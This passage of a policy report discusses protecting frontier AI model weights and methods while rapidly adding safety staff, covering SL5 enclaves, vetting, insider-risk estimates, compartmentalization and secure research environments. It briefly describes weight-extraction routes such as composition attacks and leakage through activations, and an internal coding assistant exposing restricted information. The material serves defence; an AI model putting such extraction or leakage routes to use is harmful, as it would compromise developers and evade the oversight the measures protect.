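3. She brings a public dataset of true and false statements. The company puts it in a separate staging area and scans it for text designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. Someone reviews anything the scan flags.
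4. She writes her code on the wider air-gapped network and debugs it on a less sensitive model.
5. The company tests the code and signs it.
6. If the company treats the run as a sensitive operation on the weights, two people authorise it, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian.
7. The code runs in the enclave. She cannot open a session there to see what is happening or change anything.
8. The code reduces the activations to a small result, such as an accuracy score for each layer, which can leave the enclave without using up the data limit.
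9. If there is a bug, or the result suggests a better idea, she returns to step 4.

She goes through screening once, but she may go through steps 4 to 8 many times. The draft gives no times, but if testing, signing and authorisation took one working day, an experiment that needed ten revisions would take at least two working weeks. Even a fast process would change how she works, because interpretability researchers often look at one result before deciding what to measure next. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, had to keep revising their tools before the output was usable.

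A company could reduce the delay by signing a general tool once and letting researchers change its settings. Deciding how flexible to make the tool is a hard security problem. RAND points out that someone can extract the whole model by repeatedly running a program that reads just one number from the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and note that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

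Fine-tuning should be disrupted less than interpretability, even though both happen inside the enclaves. One signed training program can be reused for many runs with different data, so a newcomer mostly has to get data through screening. Evaluators and red-teamers may be able to query the model from the wider network without signed code, but they could lose access to its written reasoning. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing that reasoning from the model's answers before they leave the enclave, to save outbound data. Evaluators often need it, so a developer should let them read it inside the enclave or reserve some of the data limit for them.

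### Switching to SL5 within six months

The Task Force wants companies to have the option of running at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. It does not want them to run at SL5 from now on, because that would mean years of slow research under rules that may not yet be necessary. Six months is only enough time to turn on a system that already exists, so companies would have to build it beforehand.

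Chips take the longest to change. The draft requires AI chips that can keep the rest of the computer from reading their memory, even if an attacker controls that computer. Manufacturers have to design this protection into the chip, so a company has to ask for it years before it can buy the product. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer part of the protection, but they still rely on the server's main processor, and their makers do not claim to stop physical attacks.

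Red Zones are also hard to add to existing buildings, such as glass-fronted offices. The walls, floor and ceiling have to form an unbroken shell, and the radio shielding works best when built in from the start.

Only SenL-5 holders can escort other people into the Red Zones or authorise work on the weights, so a company needs a working vetting system and a first group of cleared custodians before it can bring in anyone else. It should also rewrite its research tools in advance so that they run as signed code. It can then use the six months to move the weights, cut outside connections and train people in the new routines.

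Six months is still longer than many surges. Discovering that a model has alarming abilities could lead a company both to expand its safety team and to switch to SL5. New staff would then learn one set of tools just before the company replaced it. A developer that expects to need SL5 should train surge staff on the SL5 tools from the start, even if the old ones are still faster.

### Whether private vetting is enough

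Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough for SL5. Their screening imitates the US security clearance system, but a company may use only sources legally open to it. They think companies may need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or a new law. They also have not settled how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard, or whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois would allow enough monitoring.

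Government clearances are not an easy substitute. Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, argued in *Security* (2025), a talk given ten months before the draft appeared, that the US clearance process is too slow for AI companies. She also said that a very high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens and that the companies could not replace them. In her view, the extreme compartmentalization typical of government programmes would reduce productivity too much. These were her own impressions from dealing with the companies, but they make it unlikely that a developer could simply hand the problem to the state.

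RAND's experts roughly estimated the chance of successful bribery or persuasion at 60–80% for criminal syndicates and above 80% for top-priority operations by the most capable states. They put the chance of placing a trained candidate inside the company at no more than 20% for syndicates, 40–60% for standard operations by leading state groups, and above 80% for the top-priority operations.

Private checks can probably catch a false CV or a large debt. They are much less likely to catch someone with a clean record whom an intelligence service has prepared for years. Thiergart and colleagues cite the weakness of private vetting as a reason to require two people for the most sensitive operations.

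### What a larger headcount does to the risk

If each of n people has an independent chance p of becoming a route to theft in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table again uses the invented p of 0.1%. The last column gives the chance that at least two people become routes to theft in the same year, which applies if nobody can steal the weights alone.

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
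|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 1.7% |

While p is small, doubling the number of people nearly doubles the risk, which is why RAND's caps matter. But a reliable two-person rule matters more. On these figures, 200 people who cannot act alone pose slightly less risk than 20 who can. This helps in a surge, because a company can enforce two-person approval in software without turning anyone away.

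The last column understates the risk if one attacker recruits both people, because their risks are no longer independent. An attacker who has taken over two laptops can also imitate two people. The rule works best when the company chooses the second person, changes the pairs often and expects the second person to understand what they are approving.

The formula also treats theft as random, but a determined attacker looks for the weakest person. Suppose one employee in a hundred would give in to the right bribe or threat, and the attacker is patient enough to study everyone. The attacker's chance of finding at least one such person is 39.5% among 50 people and 86.6% among 200. Cutting the number of people with access still helps, but the remaining risk is large. If one employee with gambling debts accounts for most of the risk, removing 25 of the 50 people at random has only an even chance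 of removing that employee.

Good monitoring lowers p by catching people early and deterring them, so RAND recommends telling staff that the company watches how they use the weights. If monitoring halves p to 0.05%, 100 people carry the same 4.9% risk as 50 did before. A surge can raise p by stretching monitoring thinner. If a company grows from 50 people to 200 with the same security team and p doubles to 0.2%, the risk rises to 33.0%, compared with 18.1% if p stays at 0.1%. The company therefore has to add people to monitor the newcomers as well as people to train them.

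## Vetting new staff quickly enough to be useful

A developer can do the simplest vetting checks, such as confirming someone's identity, before that person's first day. Deeper checks take much longer because investigators have to talk to people and follow up on what they hear, and during a surge they have many newcomers to vet at once. The developer therefore has to decide which checks must finish before a person gets access and which can continue while that person works.

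### From identity check to continuous monitoring

The sequence starts with identity, because later checks are useless if they concern the wrong person. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how North Korean operatives got IT jobs in the US with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", rooms of employers' laptops at a US address that make a worker abroad appear to be in the country. A criminal record check would miss this if the stolen identity had a clean record. Meeting the person and comparing them with their documents is quick and would stop much of this, so a developer shouldn't skip it even in an urgent surge.

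The employer then checks criminal records and past jobs. For more sensitive roles it also looks at finances and foreign ties, since an attacker can use large debts or business interests abroad to pressure someone. Somebody then weighs the results and decides what the new employee may access. Monitoring starts on the employee's first day and continues until they leave. Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly, because an employee's finances and contacts can change.

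Staff with less access need fewer checks. Just Security's 2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes three levels of vetting. For most employees, the company would only check their immigration status and compare their names with government lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the most thorough investigation. The draft SL5 standard applies the same idea with five sensitivity levels.

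Grading the checks saves time because newcomers have to queue for deep ones. Suppose four investigators can each finish two deep checks a week. Checking a hundred newcomers would take them twelve and a half weeks, but if only 16 needed a deep check, they would finish those in two. These numbers are invented, but a developer can substitute its own. Giving each newcomer the least access their task needs therefore shortens vetting as well as reducing risk, because fewer people need deep checks.

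### What a private employer can find out

A US security clearance is the government's decision that someone may see classified information. The investigation behind it is much more thorough than a company's usual background checks.

| Subject | What a private employer can check | What a clearance investigation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Documents, compared with the person | Fingerprints |
| Past conduct | Criminal records and past jobs | Interviews with family, friends, colleagues and neighbours |
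| Finances and habits | Mainly what the candidate discloses in a questionnaire | Inquiries into finances, substance use and mental health treatment, possibly with a polygraph test |
| Foreign ties | Government lists, and the candidate's answers about travel and contacts | An independent investigation of foreign contacts and travel |

According to Gekker and colleagues, standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past jobs. These checks can't show that someone is open to blackmail over money or has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer. An employer can ask about such things, but it depends more on honest answers than the government does. Someone who lies to an employer usually risks only the job, without the legal consequences that can follow from lying to a clearance investigator.

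California law also limits private checks, and most of the leading US developers have their headquarters there. If an employer in the state buys an investigative report on a candidate from an outside firm, it must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. Just Security cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He said these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate.

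Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. This would avoid the disclosure problem, but the company would restrict people without knowing why, and a candidate could not correct a mistake.

In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships may take several forms, including help with vetting, so a developer cannot assume it will get that help.

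Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to strengthen company vetting. The government could extend formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or investigators could run only some of the checks, such as those for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The second option looks better suited to a surge. The industry, government and academic experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance, so they did not see vetting as the main defence.

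### How long government vetting takes

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) concluded that the US government's existing routes for bringing in outside AI experts during a crisis are far too slow.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Federal hiring through an expedited route | Three to six months |
| Secret clearance | Several months |
| Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information (secrets restricted to a named group) | Six months to over a year |
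| Acceptance of an existing clearance by another agency | Sometimes weeks or months |
| Computers, accounts and building passes | A few weeks |

These figures are rough, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy based some of its findings on expert interviews. But even if the true times were half as long, a developer that applied for Top Secret clearances after a crisis began might not receive them until it was over.

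These figures are for the government, not AI companies. A company can choose its own hiring process, and a check without interviews of neighbours should be much faster. Each developer should therefore time its own checks before a surge and record the slowest cases as well as the average. The last row of the table probably applies to companies too, since new staff who pass vetting still need a working account.

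### Four ways to shorten the wait

A developer can do the vetting before a crisis. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes a national AI reserve corps of cleared experts who keep their normal jobs, train together regularly and serve for short periods when the government calls them. They would have a legal status for people expected to work no more than 130 days a year. A simpler version is a "zero-hour" arrangement, in which an agency hires and clears someone who then does no work until a crisis.

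NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea "novel and untested" and listed clearance times among its practical problems. The reserve is meant to support the government, so a developer can't rely on it for staff and might lose people to it. A shared reserve also fails if everyone needs the same experts at once. The institute expects companies to resist lending employees during a crisis, when the companies need them most.

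A developer can build its own reserve from employees in other teams, former staff and academics. Employees are the best candidates, because they have already passed some checks and know the developer's systems. But checks become outdated, and a list of people who would get access in an emergency would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The developer should repeat the checks at set intervals and protect the list.

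Interim access lets someone start after an initial review of their paperwork, while the full investigation continues. Experts told the institute that interim clearances can save several months, though some agencies restrict them so heavily that the person can do little useful work. But if interim access starts after two weeks and the full check takes twelve, a planted candidate has ten weeks to act. Interim access therefore suits work where the company can limit the damage, such as querying a model through a monitored service, but not raw weight access, because a theft of weights can't be undone.

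A developer could also recognise a clearance that another body has granted. Government agencies are supposed to recognise each other's clearances, but differing standards on matters such as past drug use can still delay a transfer, even when the person holds a higher clearance than the new job requires. A company could decide faster, but would have to trust a judgement without seeing the evidence behind it. The judgement may also be old, and the government requires a new clearance after more than 24 months without access to classified information. A clearance is also weak evidence of whether someone would take secrets to a rival company.

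Developers might accept each other's vetting too, which would help if they lent one another safety staff. An attacker could then apply to the company with the weakest checks and use its approval to enter the others, so the developers would need to agree on a minimum standard first.

Staged access gives a newcomer narrow permissions that widen over time, so colleagues have a chance to get to know them and the full investigation has time to finish. It does little against a patient attacker, since an intelligence service that has prepared someone for years can wait another six months. A fixed waiting period can also defeat the purpose of a surge, because nobody hired for a three-month emergency will get deeper access if it opens after six months.

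Time served is therefore a poor reason by itself to widen someone's access. The company should widen access when a specific check has finished and a task requires it, and should consult someone who has worked with the newcomer. Vetting people in advance is still the best of the four approaches, because only it removes most of the wait without giving access to people the company has barely checked. The other three are useful mainly for people the company did not know it would need.

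### Foreign nationals

Only US citizens can get a US security clearance, although the government has other ways to give foreigners limited access. A developer that copied this rule would lose many of its best people. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the US in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who are foreign nationals is lower, but even half of it would be too many to replace in a surge.

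China is the hardest case. Just Security also cites MacroPolo, an AI talent tracker, which found that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had their first degree from China. The same tracker found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. China actively recruits AI researchers, so people whom American companies turn away may end up working for the country those companies are worried about.

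Employers have serious reasons to exclude foreign nationals from the most sensitive work. A government can threaten relatives who live under its control, a private employer has little chance of verifying someone's past in a country that won't cooperate, and a ban is quick to apply. But nationality is a crude substitute for asking people directly about their foreign ties, because naturalised citizens can also have relatives abroad and a foreign national may have no remaining ties to the government in question.

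Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff, half of them foreign nationals, and one of the foreign nationals is working for a hostile state. A ban on foreign nationals would remove the spy along with 499 innocent people. Suppose instead that the developer vets all staff individually, with a 50 percent chance of catching the spy and a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging anyone else. Vetting would then flag about 50 innocent people. The ban is more likely to catch the spy, but it affects ten times as many innocent people, and it stops working if the hostile state recruits a citizen instead.

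Even with the better method, almost everyone flagged is innocent. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look or temporarily narrower access, rather than automatic dismissal. For most roles, Just Security's case for judging contacts and conduct individually is stronger than the case for exclusion. For the few roles with raw weight access, a developer might reasonably leave a position empty until it can resolve a serious doubt about a candidate.

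Export law adds a constraint that vetting cannot remove. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's country, though permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under these rules. Someone who needs a licence must stay away from the controlled work until the licence arrives, and each application covers only one person. Just Security points out that an unreleased model can generate controlled information on demand, so it recommends logging employees' questions and the model's answers.

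Separate rules on military technology are stricter, and the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests keeping affected employees away from tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers, such as some chemical and biological evaluations, while letting them use the model for other work. In a surge, a manager should check whether these rules apply to someone before assigning them to an evaluation team, because a licence application could easily outlast the project.

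### The June 2026 directive

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the US. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It also stopped its foreign employees from using them, according to Just Security.

The government ended the restriction in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access.

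Just Security does not describe how the lockout affected employees' work. A foreign evaluator or red-teamer assigned to either model would presumably have had to stop or switch to another model for up to eighteen days. Colleagues who were US citizens or permanent residents could have taken over only if they knew the work well enough.

The agreement that ended the lockout covered only those two models, so the government could order another lockout. A developer should make sure no critical safety task depends entirely on people whom such an order would exclude. It can do this by training a second person for each task, without taking the work away from the first.

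Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order. Whether or not he was right, the episode shows how quickly a government can turn an export rule into a rule about which staff may do safety work.

### What vetting would have caught

The former Google engineer convicted by a jury in January 2026 took the documents while he was already an employee. Police arrested him in March 2024, according to The Indian Express.

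His case is better evidence for monitoring than for stricter vetting, though Gekker and colleagues cite it as a sign that conventional background checks may be insufficient. A more thorough check at hiring might have found a worrying foreign tie, but it could not have found thefts that had not happened yet. An alert when an employee moves hundreds of confidential pages to a private account could stop such thefts more directly.

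The OpenAI case is still an accusation. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The engineer has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that he is out of custody and that prosecutors have asked a judge to send him back.

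His history would not have looked alarming in an ordinary check. He had lived in the US for 15 years and had been a permanent resident since 2020, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Export law's limits on foreign persons would therefore not have applied to him. OpenAI hired him in July 2025, and prosecutors date his alleged contacts with Saudi officials to August and September 2026. If those dates are right, no check at hiring could have found the contacts.

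Later checks might have raised questions about the Saudi engineer. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he hosted a round table attended by the Saudi communications minister. A rule requiring staff in sensitive roles to report contacts with foreign officials would at least have given OpenAI a reason to ask about the event. But plenty of engineers meet officials from their home country for innocent reasons, and his lawyer says he has no covert ties to the Saudi government.

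A routine check of the conference room turned up the recorder behind the television. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that security camera footage then allegedly showed the engineer looking for it there, in a room he was not authorised to enter. Prosecutors say he recorded dozens of meetings during September, so the recording may have gone on for weeks before anyone noticed. A better lock on the room, or an alert about his alleged searches for executives' meetings, would probably have helped more than another reference from a former employer. OpenAI said it had no sign that he improperly accessed weights or source code.

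The Google thefts and the alleged OpenAI recordings cannot show how well vetting works, because both cases involve people who were hired. Candidates rejected after a failed check, who may include plants using false names, never appear in court. Still, the thefts and the alleged recordings took place after hiring, and a developer that spends its whole security budget for a surge on pre-hire checks would have little left to detect such acts. It should finish identity and record checks before giving any access, start monitoring on the first day, and save long investigations for the few people who could copy the weights.

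## Dividing information among teams, and what new staff then cannot see

A new employee who passes vetting and gets query access to a model may still be unable to interpret its behavior. Suppose she is an evaluator and finds that the model answers questions about dangerous viruses badly. The developer may have removed virology papers from the training data, so the model lacks the knowledge. Or it may have trained the model to hold back, in which case someone who stole the weights could undo that training and get good answers. The test scores could look the same either way. Someone on the training team could tell her the reason in one sentence, but if she isn't allowed to know about the training, she may spend a week on fine-tuning experiments to find out.

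Compartmentalization limits what new staff can see by giving each person only the information their work requires. A developer can set these limits separately from its rules about weights. For example, it can let hundreds of people query a model while telling almost none of them how it trained the model, or it can restrict access to the weights while letting safety staff read nearly everything else.

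### Why knowledge is harder to lock up than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It draws on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts. Algorithmic insights are valuable because they save computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

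A company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. Some of the most valuable methods are also very short, so an outbound data limit that would stop someone copying terabytes of weights would not keep these methods from leaking. Workshop participants said that an insight as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

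The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party. They also rated learning secrets from former employees as feasible even for amateurs. This matters in a surge because many newcomers will leave after a few months. The company can close their accounts, but they will still remember what they learned. That is a good reason to tell temporary staff less than permanent staff, even when both have passed the same checks.

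It is hard to say whether stolen weights or stolen methods do more harm. A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen training method. However, the method can improve every later model the thief builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore let a developer choose separate security levels for weights and methods, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods. That combination looks attractive for a surge, since most safety staff need context far more often than access to the weight files.

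### What the five levels do to a newcomer

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how the levels work by following one request through all of them. Dr Chen, a researcher who chooses training data, wants to know how another team's training recipe depends on the data. The last column of this table combines their measures with inferences about what a new employee would experience.

| Insight level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What a newcomer faces |
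|---|---|---|
| 1 | She reads the whole recipe in an internal repository | Can read almost everything after logging in |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary | Sees their own team's material and has to learn whom to ask for the rest |
| 3 | Someone on the other team writes a summary without the secret techniques and sends it through a logged channel | Background screening, a confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and training in the handling rules |
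| 4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker that identifies her | Limits on travel, reporting of personal relationships that could create a conflict or expose them to pressure, remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | She does not know who works on the recipe, so administrators pass on her request and two people hand over the answer on a storage device | A government clearance or equivalent, no remote work, one top compartment at a time, possibly housing on site |

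Level 2 costs little and already prevents one stolen password from exposing every team's work. But it relies on people knowing whom to ask, and newcomers don't, so each needs a colleague who can direct their questions to the right person.

Level 3 makes this harder, because each compartment has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, and only authorised people may know what the codewords mean. A newcomer may therefore not know which compartment to ask about. Monitoring software also raises an alert when someone requests material from several compartments, since a spy might do that, but so might anyone investigating an incident. The security team should record in advance which safety staff investigate incidents, or it will waste time on false alarms about them.

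For level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest planting slightly altered training recipes and settings, so that a leaked copy reveals who leaked it. This could directly damage safety research, because a researcher who traces a fault using a false setting could reach the wrong conclusion. A developer that does this should alter only details that cannot affect anyone's research, or give safety staff a way to confirm a setting before they rely on it.

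Summaries work for Dr Chen because she knows what to ask. Someone investigating strange behaviour in a model often doesn't, and the person writing the summary may leave out the crucial detail because it seems unimportant. Summaries suit routine questions, but at least a few investigators need to read the original documents.

As with weights, the experts disagreed about the most burdensome measures, mainly over whether protecting the insights was worth the disruption. Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that the strictest rules for weights would affect only small groups. Equally strict rules for methods would affect more people, because many more people know the methods than need to open the weight files.

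### Fast hiring under secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The best-documented case of rapid hiring under secrecy is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It began in 1942 and employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote in his memoir that he wanted everyone to understand their own part in the effort and "that, and nothing more" (quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his*, 2025). According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and everyone needed Groves's permission to travel between sites.

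Scientists objected to these divisions, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, insisted on weekly colloquia where they could discuss the work across groups. According to the Nuclear Museum, he considered such exchanges essential for solving difficult problems. The physicist Richard Feynman's experience supports this view. Before moving to Los Alamos, he visited the project's groups in Chicago and had each explain a problem in enough detail for him to start work on it. In *Los Alamos from Below*, Feynman (1976) recalled suggesting a different approach to one group, which then solved its problem in half an hour after being stuck for three months.

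Openness also carried a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the laboratory's secrets to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartments might have limited what he could give away, though he would still have known the secrets of his own work.

The openness did not extend to everyone. The army had sent young soldiers with engineering ability to run the laboratory's punched-card calculating machines, and nobody told them what the numbers meant. When Feynman took over the group, Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain. Feynman remembered a "complete transformation". The soldiers worked at night without supervision and invented faster methods. Their output rose from three problems in nine months to nine in three months.

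That is nine times as fast, which Feynman rounded up to "nearly ten times". The historical record partly supports his claim. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, found that the group went from less than one problem a month to 12 in the four months from April to July 1945. That matches Feynman's later rate of three a month, but on Archer's figures alone the speed-up could have been little more than threefold. Elsewhere in Feynman's account, a colleague puts the group's output at nearly two problems a month.

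Other things had changed too. The group started using more powerful machines in November 1944. In January 1945 Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel, who by Feynman's account had been playing with the machines instead of supervising. Archer attributes a major part of the speed-up to running up to three problems at once, with different coloured cards for each. Running problems in parallel could explain at most a threefold speed-up. It may also have resulted from telling the soldiers the purpose of their work, since Archer says they found more efficient ways to work afterwards.

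The timing seems to support Feynman's account, because output rose months after the new machines arrived. But Archer says only that the explanation "probably" came in March 1945, when the group finished no problems, so the order of events is uncertain.

Feynman's account is good evidence of what he did and how the soldiers reacted. It cannot show how fast they would have become without the explanation, and he told the story three decades later, presenting himself as the man who fixed the problem. *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) gives him a more modest role, as a consultant to the group while he led another one. But explaining the purpose took only one lecture, and even a small part of the improvement would have justified it. A developer could likewise tell fifty new monitors what kind of misbehaviour it fears and why, without revealing how it trained the model.

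### A hazard that nobody knew to ask about

Feynman's story about Oak Ridge, the site that purified uranium for the bomb, is more relevant to safety staff. Most workers there did not know what the uranium was for. The physicist Emilio Segrè went to help them measure it and saw them wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. When he asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, they said yes.

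The army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a tenth of that amount, or much less, could start a deadly reaction. People at Los Alamos knew this, but the rules did not let them share it outside the lab. The plant's workers could not have asked for the information because they did not know the danger existed.

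When Los Alamos sent Feynman to fix the problem, an officer passed on an instruction to tell the Oak Ridge staff what to do without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility otherwise. The colonel in charge agreed, and Oak Ridge then set up small groups to do their own calculations.

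This account is also one man's recollection, but the weakness in need-to-know exists even if he misremembered. Somebody has to recognise who needs the information, and when a danger is unfamiliar, there may be nobody who can. AI developers face the same difficulty when a training team makes a change that seems harmless to them but would worry an evaluator.

### How to draw the compartments

A developer should start with a list of secrets, such as a training recipe or the make-up of a dataset, and ask who needs each one. If it starts with departments instead, newcomers will learn every secret in the department they join and none from other departments. Some secrets aren't worth compartmentalizing, because outsiders may be able to infer them from the product or other researchers may be about to discover them independently.

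For each secret, the developer can then decide what other people may know about it. These examples are illustrative:

| Secret | Who needs all of it | What other safety staff can usually know |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Training engineers | Which stages changed since the last model, and what each was meant to do |
| Training data | The data team, and whoever scans it for planted documents | Which topics the team filtered out, and any suspicious passages |
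| Ways to run the model more cheaply | Engineers who run the service | Whether the version they test differs from the one customers use |
| Working attacks on the safeguards | Red-teamers and the people repairing the safeguards | Which kinds of attack succeed, without the exact wording |

The last row concerns a secret that safety staff create themselves, a list of working attacks. The list is useful to a criminal even without the weights, so safety teams should expect limits on their own documents too.

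Dividing information among more teams limits what one disloyal employee can leak, but it also makes any one team less likely to see related incidents. Suppose a developer divides its information evenly among eight teams, so that one employee can leak only an eighth of it. If two incidents have the same cause and each reaches one of the teams at random, the chance that the same team sees both is one in eight.

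Safety staff therefore need a way to get information from every compartment. A small group should receive incident reports from all teams, because it can spot patterns in them without knowing the training recipe. If it finds a pattern, it can ask for the details it needs. Its members will still learn a lot, so they need thorough vetting. At level 5, nobody may work in several top compartments at once, so the group could not routinely receive those details. The developer would have to bring together one person from each compartment to discuss a serious incident.

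*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes similar routes for a hypothetical government AI project. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predetermined list. These fixed triggers would help with the Oak Ridge problem because nobody would have to suspect a danger before passing on the information. But they can only cover dangers that someone has thought to list, so teams should also report changes they cannot explain.

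For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year it cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. CRITIC sends information up to leaders, but a safety team often needs to send it to another team. An emergency message should therefore also reach the group that reads incident reports.

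The developer should name one person who can grant context access within a working day, plus a deputy. Both need the authority to approve requests, as the colonel at Oak Ridge had, and enough technical knowledge to judge them. If neither decides in time, the request should go to a named executive. Granting overdue requests automatically would let an attacker gain access by sending them when the decision-maker is busy.

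If 40 newcomers each ask three questions a week and each question takes 20 minutes, answering them could be a full-time job of 40 hours a week. Many questions will be the same, so the decision-maker should keep a list of approved answers that any new evaluator can read. At level 4, which requires two approvals for the most sensitive material, both approvers need deputies.

The decision-maker should also log every refusal, with the reason, the wait and any partial answer given instead. Someone outside the team that owns the secret should read the log weekly and overturn bad decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that a channel for safety objections should have to resolve each concern as well as record it. The log needs protection too, because an outsider could learn from it where the secrets are and what the safety staff are worried about.

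### Signs that the compartments are too tight or too loose

Repeated work is a common sign that compartments are too tight. Two teams may build the same test, for example, or one may spend days finding a flaw that another has already fixed. Staff may also discover that incidents are linked only when people from different teams happen to talk. A developer can check for this by measuring how long it took someone to connect incidents it now knows were related. It should also look for questions that wait on one person, since an investigation could stop while that person is on holiday.

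Newcomers who expect a refusal may stop asking for information, so the number of refusals can fall even though the compartments are as restrictive as before. A manager should ask them directly what they would have liked to know during the past week.

People also work around rules that take too much of their time. Feynman described a colleague after the war who decided which Los Alamos documents the government could declassify. He got tired of walking to the guarded library vault, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman opened one by guessing its combination came from the mathematical constant e, 2.71828, and found that the same combination opened the others. Because the vault was inconvenient, there was now a complete second set of the secrets with much weaker protection. Private folders and unofficial chat groups at an AI company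 deserve the same concern, but if the company closes them without making the official route faster, staff will probably create new ones.

Compartments are too loose if many people hold permissions they never use, or if a random employee can describe the training recipe. A single permission can expose a lot. OpenAI's code, for example, was widely readable until the company restricted it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to someone who could not have opened the files. An assistant should therefore have only the permissions of the person using it. The security team can test this by logging in as a new employee and asking the assistant for the training recipe.

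## Building research environments that keep weights out of researchers' hands

An evaluator who has passed vetting and knows enough about a model still needs somewhere to experiment on it. If the developer gives her the weight files, she can copy them. In a secure research environment, the files stay on protected machines, and she sends those machines instructions and gets back only the results. There are four main designs, which a developer can combine.

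| Design | Tasks it serves | What it blocks | What can still get out | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and inference service | Evaluation, red-teaming, safety fine-tuning, training flawed test models | Reading the weight files | Answers that a rival could train on | On sale for open-weight models of up to about a trillion parameters |
| Remote execution of interpretability code | Reading and changing activations | Running arbitrary programs next to the weights | Activations, and weights rebuilt from them | Works for open-weight models, but needs hardening for secret ones |
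| Confidential computing | Mostly querying a model | Spying by whoever runs the machines | Anything the approved software hands over | Moving from demonstrations to production for queries, less advanced for research |
| Enclave with an outbound limit | Any task, including custom interpretability code | Fast copying of the weights | Short secrets, and the weights over months | In a draft standard, with no agreed limit |

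### A service that does the training

Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by Mira Murati, sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. InfoQ (2025) covered its launch in October 2025. As Thinking Machines' *Tinker* explains, a researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer without AI chips, and the company's servers do the heavy calculation. One round of training goes like this:

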